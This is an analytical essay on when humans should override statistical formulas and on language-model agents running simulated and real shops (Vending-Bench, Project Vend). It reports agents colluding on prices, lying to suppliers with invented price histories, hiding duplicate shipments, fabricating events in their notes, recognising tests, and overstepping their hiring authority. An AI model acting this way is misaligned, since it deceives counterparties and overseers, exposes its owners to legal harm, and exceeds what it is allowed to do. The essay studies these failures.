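Grove and Meehl reject the objection, often made by people who distrust formulas, that each case is unique. They give the example of a patient who asks her doctor how often an operation succeeds and is told that statistics don't apply to her because she is an individual. She would still be right to want the figure. However, the best-known example of when to overrule a formula is also Meehl's. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, an observer who knows he has a broken leg should ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare, and perhaps nobody in the data behind it had one.

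The employee on protected leave is a similar case, since one fact missing from the timecards reverses the right decision. But anyone allowed to overrule a formula because of a broken leg can also overrule it for weaker reasons. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost rules out a trip to the cinema. Looking tired at lunch is much weaker evidence that the man won't go, though it may seem comparable to the observer.

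Some arithmetic shows how selective she has to be. Say the formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right, and she reverses 100 of them. If she chooses no better than at random, she will correct about 10 errors and spoil about 90 correct predictions, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 180. To break even, she needs 50 of her 100 reversals to be right. She has to find cases in which the formula fails five times as often as usual. (This again treats all errors as equally serious.)

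People overrule formulas too often for several reasons. Dawes points out that they easily remember the times when a hunch was more accurate than a formula, and that some predictions make themselves come true. A waiter who expects a poor tip, for example, may serve the table carelessly and get one. People also judge formulas harshly for their mistakes. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor the formula's developer knew of any clinician who did better. Any formula that is right 90% of the time will make some errors that an observer would have avoided, and she will notice these more easily than the errors she would have made in its place.

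Anyone who uses both methods still has to decide which prevails when they disagree about whether to admit an applicant. In a study by Melton, which Meehl's book also covers, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the formula alone. The result was only of borderline significance, but much larger studies of people overriding formulas have since had similar results.

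### Bail and the missing outcomes

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a good test for an algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on records from New York City and compared its choices with the judges'.

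The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. Suppose judges tend to jail defendants who seem agitated in court, and agitation predicts trouble but does not appear in the records. An algorithm trained on released defendants would learn mostly from calm people. It would therefore underestimate the risk of releasing the agitated ones, and the recorded outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

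Kleinberg and colleagues handled part of the problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In a hypothetical example, one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. The lenient judge's 90 all have recorded outcomes, so the researchers don't have to guess at any. They can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail, which leaves 80 released, the same number as the strict judge. If nine of these 80 miss a court date, against 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has made better choices about which additional defendants to jail.

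This method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed, so a simulation of the whole system needs assumptions about those people. In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The researchers found similar results in a national dataset. These are estimates from past records, and no court tried the policy as part of the study.

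A judge may also have other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities, and an algorithm that predicts missed court dates better could do worse on those. In the researchers' simulation, violent crime fell too, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. These results answer the objection for the aims the researchers measured, though a judge could have others.

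The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as the older studies had built formulas to imitate clinicians. The results suggested that judges treat noise as signal. If so, the details that judges see in court but that aren't in the algorithm's data may make the judges' decisions worse.

### Managers and judges who overrule

The bail simulation compared judges with an algorithm they were not using. Two other studies examined people who were given a recommendation and could reject it, a setup closer to human sign-off.

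Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired workers for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a job test at about 130 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, but those who did so more often made worse hires on average than managers with similar applicants, measured by how long the workers stayed. If the managers had been overruling the test because of something useful they learned about the applicants, their hires should have been better.

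Length of stay is a narrow measure, since a manager might reasonably choose someone who will be excellent for a year over someone who will be adequate for two. The selective labels problem also arises here, because a firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. And the result concerns managers' hires on average, so some individual exceptions may have been correct. It is still evidence against a general policy of letting managers overrule the test whenever they see fit.

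In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied individual bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Because outcomes exist only for released defendants, they developed methods for estimating the accuracy of those overrides. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

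The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers have suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. Their results are the clearest sign in this research that disciplined use of local knowledge can improve on a statistical rule.

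Meehl wondered in 1954 whether the best clinicians in a study were reliably good or just the luckiest of a mediocre group. The evidence on how the better judges use information suggests their advantage isn't all luck, but a court would want to see it persist in later cases before relying on it. If the advantage persists, the court could let those judges override the algorithm and ask the others to give reasons or consult a colleague. The court would need a record of each judge's overrides and their outcomes, which few people who defend human sign-off in general terms ask for.

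### What carries over to language models

These studies weaken the assumptions that a person with more context will make better decisions and that someone with the power to correct a rule will use that power well. Neither finding depends on how the rule works, so both are relevant to oversight of a language model, although experiments on human-AI teams test such oversight more directly.

The formulas' success is harder to extend to AI agents. Each formula answered one fixed question, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, and the answer eventually became known. People had chosen the question and the data, and usually knew whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes says that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. An agent running a shop has to decide for itself whether the day's problem is a late delivery or an unhappy employee, and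 it cannot look this up in a table of past outcomes.

People also set the goals, and they must do so before a formula can add anything up. In the 1970s Denver's police wanted new ammunition, and the two sides in the dispute argued over particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman got policymakers to name their goals, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

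A language model that reads a personnel file and recommends dismissal may resemble the clinicians more than the formulas. Grove and Meehl count a method as mechanical only if its predictions are exactly reproducible. A language model may give a different answer when someone rewords the question, and it has no fixed list of factors with known weights. Running on a computer does not give it the consistency that helped the formulas outperform the clinicians. Researchers have to measure whether it combines evidence better than people do for each kind of decision.

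Early studies suggest a way to divide the work between judgment and a formula. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, some quite speculative. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff's overall forecasts identified 52% and 49%. A language model could take the psychiatrists' place by reading documents and rating particular features, and a fixed formula could combine the ratings. An employer could then check the ratings and the formula separately, which is harder when the model gives a single verdict.

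The cardiologist in Jordan wanted proof from his own hospital, and that is a fair request to make of any such system. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians seldom check their own predictions locally either, and that testing a formula takes little more than tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That works for a parole forecast but less well for dismissals, because an employer sees how the people it kept turned out and never learns how the people it dismissed would have done. A system could wrongly dismiss good workers and still have an excellent record on everyone who remained.

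## Simulated businesses and other tests of long tasks

A manager makes a series of decisions that depend on each other, unlike a parole formula, which makes one prediction about one person. The stock she orders in March limits what she can sell in April, and a supplier she pays late may refuse her next order. This work requires long-run coherence, which means keeping to goals, rules and earlier decisions over weeks or months. Researchers test for it by having a language model run a simulated business, where nobody loses money in a bankruptcy and every model starts from the same position.

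### A year with a vending machine

In the best-known of these tests, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or drifted into irrelevant activity, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived because their delivery date had come. When it found nothing to put in the machine, it declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

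Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and pays for its orders. The goods arrive at a storage site, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets the prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash itself. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

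Andon Labs also added more problems to the new version, based on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

An example with invented figures shows why suppliers matter so much. Suppose a snack costs the agent $1 and sells for $2, and customers buy ten a day, for a daily profit of $10. If a 10% price rise cuts sales by 15%, the agent sells 8.5 a day at a margin of $1.20 and makes $10.20, only 20 cents more. If it instead keeps the old price but pays a supplier $1.40 per snack, its daily profit falls from $10 to $6. An agent that accepts the first quote it receives can therefore lose a large part of its income without making a dramatic mistake.

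None of these decisions is very hard, but there are a great many of them. According to a slide from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, a Vending-Bench run takes about 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks listed take 175 or fewer. Andon Labs says that a full year produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. According to an unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's context window holds 69,000 tokens and automatically drops older text. If that is right, the window can hold only about a thousandth of the year's output at any moment, and the agent depends on notes for the rest.

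### The leaderboard and two human yardsticks

The most recent standings are in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in mid-November by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is second. The table adds other balances from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but omits some models with scores in this range.

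| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (12th) | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Each figure averages only five or six runs, and runs differ a lot. Andon Labs gives Opus 5 a margin of $2,094 in either direction, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is very weak evidence that it runs the business better. The larger differences are more informative. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, so newer models don't always make more money. More expensive models don't either, since GPT-6 Sol made more than Opus 5.5 but cost $104 in fees for a year, compared with $476 for Opus 5.5.

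It is unclear how these balances compare with what a person would earn. In the first version of the test, one person played once and finished with a net worth of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, so models had already passed the human result in early 2025. But one attempt by one person can't show whether a typical shop manager would have made $400 or $4,000.

For the second version, the human benchmark is an estimate by its designers, Andon Labs, that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, reports this estimate and concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of the estimate. However, nobody has measured how much a person actually earns in this simulation. The estimate comes from people who know how the simulation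 works, and an experienced manager without that knowledge might fall well short of it.

The models look better than people when compared with the $844 figure and much worse when compared with the $63,000 figure. The reliability argument needs a comparison with a group of working shop managers who are given the same inbox, suppliers and year. This would be expensive, since a run involves thousands of messages, but a shorter simulated period would be better than nothing.

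The models are at least improving steadily. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores and found a rise of $822 a month. At that pace, the record would take more than four and a half years to reach $63,000. A new way of bargaining could make that much sooner, but progress could also level off.

### Price-fixing among competing agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. In July 2026 Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 against each other. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents were told that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

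The agents soon began to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across the games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The article also gives $11,182 as Opus 5's winning total, but that was its average when it played alone. In a real market, customers would gain when a price-fixing deal collapsed, but the company that owned the vending machine could still face prosecution for having made the deal.

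Opus 5 had information about the law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. It later proposed similar arrangements anyway, such as dividing up products or setting price floors.

Other Claude models had behaved similarly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier contest in which Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in the arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

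The newest models in the arena, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude, but all three lied to suppliers. Collusion came up about thirty times in Opus 5.5's reasoning, and the model rejected it each time. In one run, however, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. It also said it had bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for only about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

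Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the correct one was in the model's context window at the time, or if the reasoning shows the model made the number up deliberately. Models often misremember prices, so without this rule many honest errors would count as lies. The rule also means more context would not have prevented most of these lies. Either the models gave honesty too little weight against profit, which is a failure of judgment, or they pursued something their owners would not have wanted.

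The instructions are arguably to blame. The simulation's opening text tells the agent that its employer will judge it "solely" on its bank balance, and a person who took that literally might also cut corners. Adding a sentence that forbids cartels would probably make them less likely. But an employer can't list every form of misconduct in advance, just as a contract can't cover every situation, and most employees know without being told that they mustn't invent a price history.

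Deceit isn't necessary for a high score in this test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, which might suggest that honesty lowers earnings. But the company never found GPT-6 Astra lying, and Astra has the second-highest balance of any model.

### Agents that recognise the test

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth partly because of what it inferred about its situation. According to 新智元, the model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, treated customers' complaints as exam questions and doubted that its trading partners were real.

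These suspicions were partly correct, since the designers did plan for dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But the suspicions also made Fable 5.2 manage timidly. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly, paying 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs says its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result, and that its memory was also weaker.

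This makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that suspects a simulation may trade more cautiously than it would in a real shop. It may also lie more freely, because it has reason to think no supplier will lose anything. According to Vending Times, Petersson considers it unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment. The cartels are therefore fairly good evidence that these models will fix prices when nothing seems to be at stake, but weaker evidence of how they would run a business with real customers. Real customers are also harder to sell to than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems start real businesses, and all 15 on display in early December 2026 were losing money.

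### Start-ups, finance departments and shops

Other researchers have built simulations with different demands from running a vending machine, which involves only a few dozen products and no employees. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts and assigns employees to them while the payroll grows. Some clients are dishonest and try to waste the company's time. *YC-Bench* tested 12 models three times each, and only three models consistently ended with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with about $1.3 million on average. Failing to spot dishonest clients was the most common cause of bankruptcy, accounting for nearly half of the cases.

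*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests whether an AI agent, acting as chief financial officer, can keep a company solvent for 132 simulated months. Its simulator, EnterpriseArena, hides most of the company's condition. The agent can learn more through tools such as financial reports, but it has a limited budget for using them, and it must decide how much evidence it needs before acting. Across the eleven models tested, only about one run in six survived to the end. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

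Survival is a harsher measure than profit, because an agent that manages cash well for ten years and misses one crisis in the eleventh counts as a failure, as it would in reality. But a survival rate alone can't show how badly the agents managed, since it also depends on how many crises the designers included. The natural comparison would again be human finance officers playing under the same rules.

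*RetailBench* (2026) had eight models run a simulated shop and tried separating the strategy, which the model revises occasionally, from daily actions such as ordering stock. This made the shops run more steadily, but performance still fell considerably as the environments became more complex. The improvement suggests that part of the problem is execution, since an agent may make a sensible plan and then lose track of it over hundreds of small decisions.

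An agent can also fail by doing almost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which models played the video game Minecraft. GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system. Then an explosion destroyed the chest where it kept its best equipment, and it did little except grow potatoes for several hours. The headline's explanation that the model felt defeated goes beyond the evidence, but the log does show that the agent had no workable plan for starting again. An overseer who watched only for harmful actions would have had no reason to intervene.

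These results go out of date quickly. The start-up, finance and shop simulations date from spring 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) covers a robotics comparison from late November whose models include GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. None of the business results here come from those three models. The low survival rate in EnterpriseArena therefore applies to the models of early 2026, and a newer model might do much better.

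### Time horizons

To measure progress on long tasks, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, times skilled people on tasks that take them from seconds to many hours, mostly in software, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a five-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

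In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. It seems to have published no horizon for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 by October.

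Succeeding half the time is a poor qualification for making decisions alone, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. It is far shorter. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Both come from one curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To reach 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*k* has to fall to 0.25. If *k* were 1, the task would have to be a quarter as long. For Opus 4.5, *k* was only about 0.58, so the curve was fairly flat and the task had to be about 11 times shorter.

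A flat curve means that the time a task takes a person only loosely predicts whether the model will fail it. The model fails some tasks that take a person ten minutes and completes others that take a day. This may matter more to an employer than the headline figure, because a rule such as "let it decide anything under half an hour" would let through many short tasks that the model can't do.

METR's tasks also leave out most of the context this argument is about. The instructions are clear, a program can usually check the result, and the people METR timed were also mostly new to the material. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of some of METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and the AI agents' success was more consistent with the contractors'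 times than with the maintainers'. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore complete only workplace tasks that take an experienced employee an hour or less, and local knowledge would explain most of the difference.

### How errors compound

People often use simple arithmetic to argue that agents will fail at long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *s* regardless of the others. The chance of completing the task is then *s*ⁿ. With a 99% chance of success per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and with 99.9%, about 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step makes a great difference over a long task, which may partly explain why time horizons have grown so quickly.

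The same formula doesn't fit the results of Vending-Bench, where the leading models regularly finish the year with a healthy profit. Over 2,000 turns, the formula predicts that an agent that is right 99% of the time would get through the year about twice in a billion attempts, and that one that is right 99.9% of the time would do so in only 14% of runs. The leading models probably make at least one mistake per thousand turns, so the formula must be leaving something out.

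Part of the answer is that most mistakes aren't fatal. An agent that overpays for one case of soda loses a few dollars and can find a cheaper supplier next week. Agents also repair some of their errors. An agent that errs in 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of those errors before they do damage does as well as one that errs in 0.1% of steps and catches none. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a damaging error is 90%, compared with 37% if it caught none of its errors.

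Errors also come in clusters. An agent might misunderstand its instructions in one run out of twenty and get a fifth of the steps wrong in that run. If the other 95% of its runs were perfect, it would get 99% of steps right on average. The bad run would contain about 20 errors in every 100 steps, all in the same direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI came at the end of a run like this. The agent wrongly believed the goods had arrived, and each later step was reasonable enough given that belief.

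When failures cluster in a few runs, the average result is better but the worst case is worse. An overseer who samples one decision in fifty will probably see nothing wrong in 19 runs out of 20. The risk is greater if an employer uses copies of one model in 400 branches, because whatever misleads one copy may mislead all of them on the same day, whereas 400 human managers would make different mistakes.

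Time horizons provide a rough check on the simple formula. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but METR's curve gave 27. So a constant failure rate doesn't describe this model well, and the difficulty of individual tasks seems to matter a lot.

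The two approaches give very different estimates at the levels of reliability that unsupervised decisions may need. If Ord's formula held, Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about four minutes with 99% reliability. METR's curve, extended to the same level, gives about seven seconds. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both extend a curve well beyond what the data can support. An employer who wants 99% reliability on a certain kind of decision has to test the system on at least several hundred decisions of that kind.

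### Whether notes and tools close the gap

Better notes and tools should help a good deal if AI systems fail at long tasks because they lack context, but much less if they lack judgment.

In Petersson's original results, the failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up. The models therefore did not seem to fail because they ran out of memory, which is the simplest version of the context explanation. Andon Labs then built proper note-taking and reminder systems into the second version of the test. All the models have the same aids, but their results range from $35 for Grok 4.3, which lost nearly all of its starting money, to more than $16,000. The aids can't explain that difference, although the models' skill in using them might.

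*YC-Bench* suggests that this skill matters. Its agents keep information from early in the year only if they write it in a scratchpad. Every model had a scratchpad, and use of it was the best predictor of success. Deciding what to write down is a matter of judgment rather than memory, because the agent has to decide what will matter later. Notes can also preserve a bad decision. Once Grok 4.7 had recorded that it should hide duplicate shipments, a better memory would only have made it hide them more consistently.

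Better tools clearly help when the old tools were the obstacle. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which one of OpenAI's Astra models controlled robotic arms and had to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new controls that let it change speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The earlier failures were therefore due to the software rather than the model. But this was a short physical task with an obvious goal, and shops have few problems of that kind.

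Long-run coherence may no longer be the main limit on the best models on Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs finds that the top performers use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and are good at getting low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The remaining gap to $63,000, if that figure is realistic, would then come mostly from how well they buy and sell. Forgetting and drifting off course are still a large part of the problem for weaker models.

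Researchers could use the logs of these simulations to run a more direct test, the same one as in the timecard case. They could collect a few hundred occasions when an agent overpaid, put the lower price it had paid before back into its context window, and count how often it then haggled.

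## Live trials of AI managers

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have put AI agents in charge of small businesses with real stock and customers, and later with human employees. These trials can expose agents to problems that the designers of a simulation might not think of, such as a customer who wants to trade onions or an employee who keeps arriving late.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its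 context window. Andon Labs restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, posed as the wholesalers.

Claudius lost money, though it was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for sensitive items. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would bear the request in mind. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a large batch of the cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

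Claudius's pricing reveals more about its judgment, because here it had the relevant facts. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Another customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to an office refrigerator where the same drink was free, but Claudius did not change the price.

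Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An assistant usually serves the person it is talking to, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse a customer for the sake of an owner who isn't in the conversation.

On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee of the company corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after writing in its notes that it had met with Anthropic's security staff and that they had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. Better memory would not help an agent much if the agent recorded invented events in it.

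### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had a customer database, a web browser for checking prices, and payment links for collecting money before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

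Anthropic still withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a person before making a purchase. The recovery therefore doesn't show how well the agent would have done if it could make purchases without human approval. Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases people refused or changed, so readers can't work out how much the reviewers contributed.

Anthropic ranks requiring Claudius to follow set procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

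A checklist like this supplies missing context by making the agent look up facts that it could have looked up all along. It also meant that Claudius no longer had to judge whether a particular request needed checking. Part of the improvement therefore came from people who had made that judgment in advance. This is a good way to run a shop, but it works only for kinds of request that somebody has foreseen.

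It is unclear how much each change helped, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over the same months with no clean break between phases. Anthropic also notes that its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so fewer requests may explain some of the fall in unwise discounts.

### An AI supervisor with the same faults

Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive, hoping it would stop Claudius from giving so much away. Seymour Cash set sales targets and declared that all financial decisions needed its approval.

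After the chief executive's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds, which cost the shop the full price rather than part of it, and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, so it turned down roughly one in nine. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

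An invented example shows how the discount figure could mislead. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $20 each month, or $400 in total. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives away $40 in discounts and $600 in refunds. The supervisor has met its discount target, but the shop is giving away $240 more each month. Anthropic doesn't publish the totals, so the real shop may have given away either more or less overall.

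According to Anthropic, the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. They also encouraged each other. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

A second check loses most of its value when the supervisor has the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in 10% of cases. If the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the agent's and it misses one error in ten, wrong decisions get through in 1% of cases. If it instead misses eight in ten of the agent's errors because of shared blind spots, and one in ten of the rest, they get through in 8.2% of cases. A supervisor built on a different company's model might share fewer faults, but an employer would have to measure that.

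Adding an agent worked better when it had a separate job. Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, made a decent profit on many products and let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

### Onions, a security guard and an election

Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick the shop, and some of their attempts tested the agents' judgment. In one, an engineer asked to lock in a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than $0.65 a pound. If they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.

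Few human shopkeepers have heard of the Onion Futures Act, so the agent's ignorance of it is weak evidence of poor judgment. The agent also dropped the plan as soon as it learned of the law, as we would expect if it had lacked only that fact. But the contract would have been foolish even if it had been legal. At a January price of 80 cents, the shop would have lost $60, and at 50 cents it would have gained $60. The shop was offering to bet on onion prices without charging for the risk. A sensible manager of a snack business would have asked what the shop stood to gain, and apparently neither agent did.

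In another case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves, though nobody had identified them, and then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius replied that the plan would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway, which suggests that information about the limit on its authority was available to it but that it had not applied it. Missing context explains little here, since the minimum wage is easy to look up.

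The AI chief executive nearly lost its job in a vote about its name. One employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg", and another claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After somebody proposed "Big Mihir" instead, Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore the AI to its post. Claudius needed to check who was making the claim and whether anything supported it. More information would not have solved the problem, because the false claim was part of the information Claudius had.

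Customers elsewhere found the same weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) includes a conversation in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked to spend $1,000 on the same offer, which would have bought $50,000 of credit. The agent rated his trustworthiness ten out of ten and welcomed the cash.

### Andon Market

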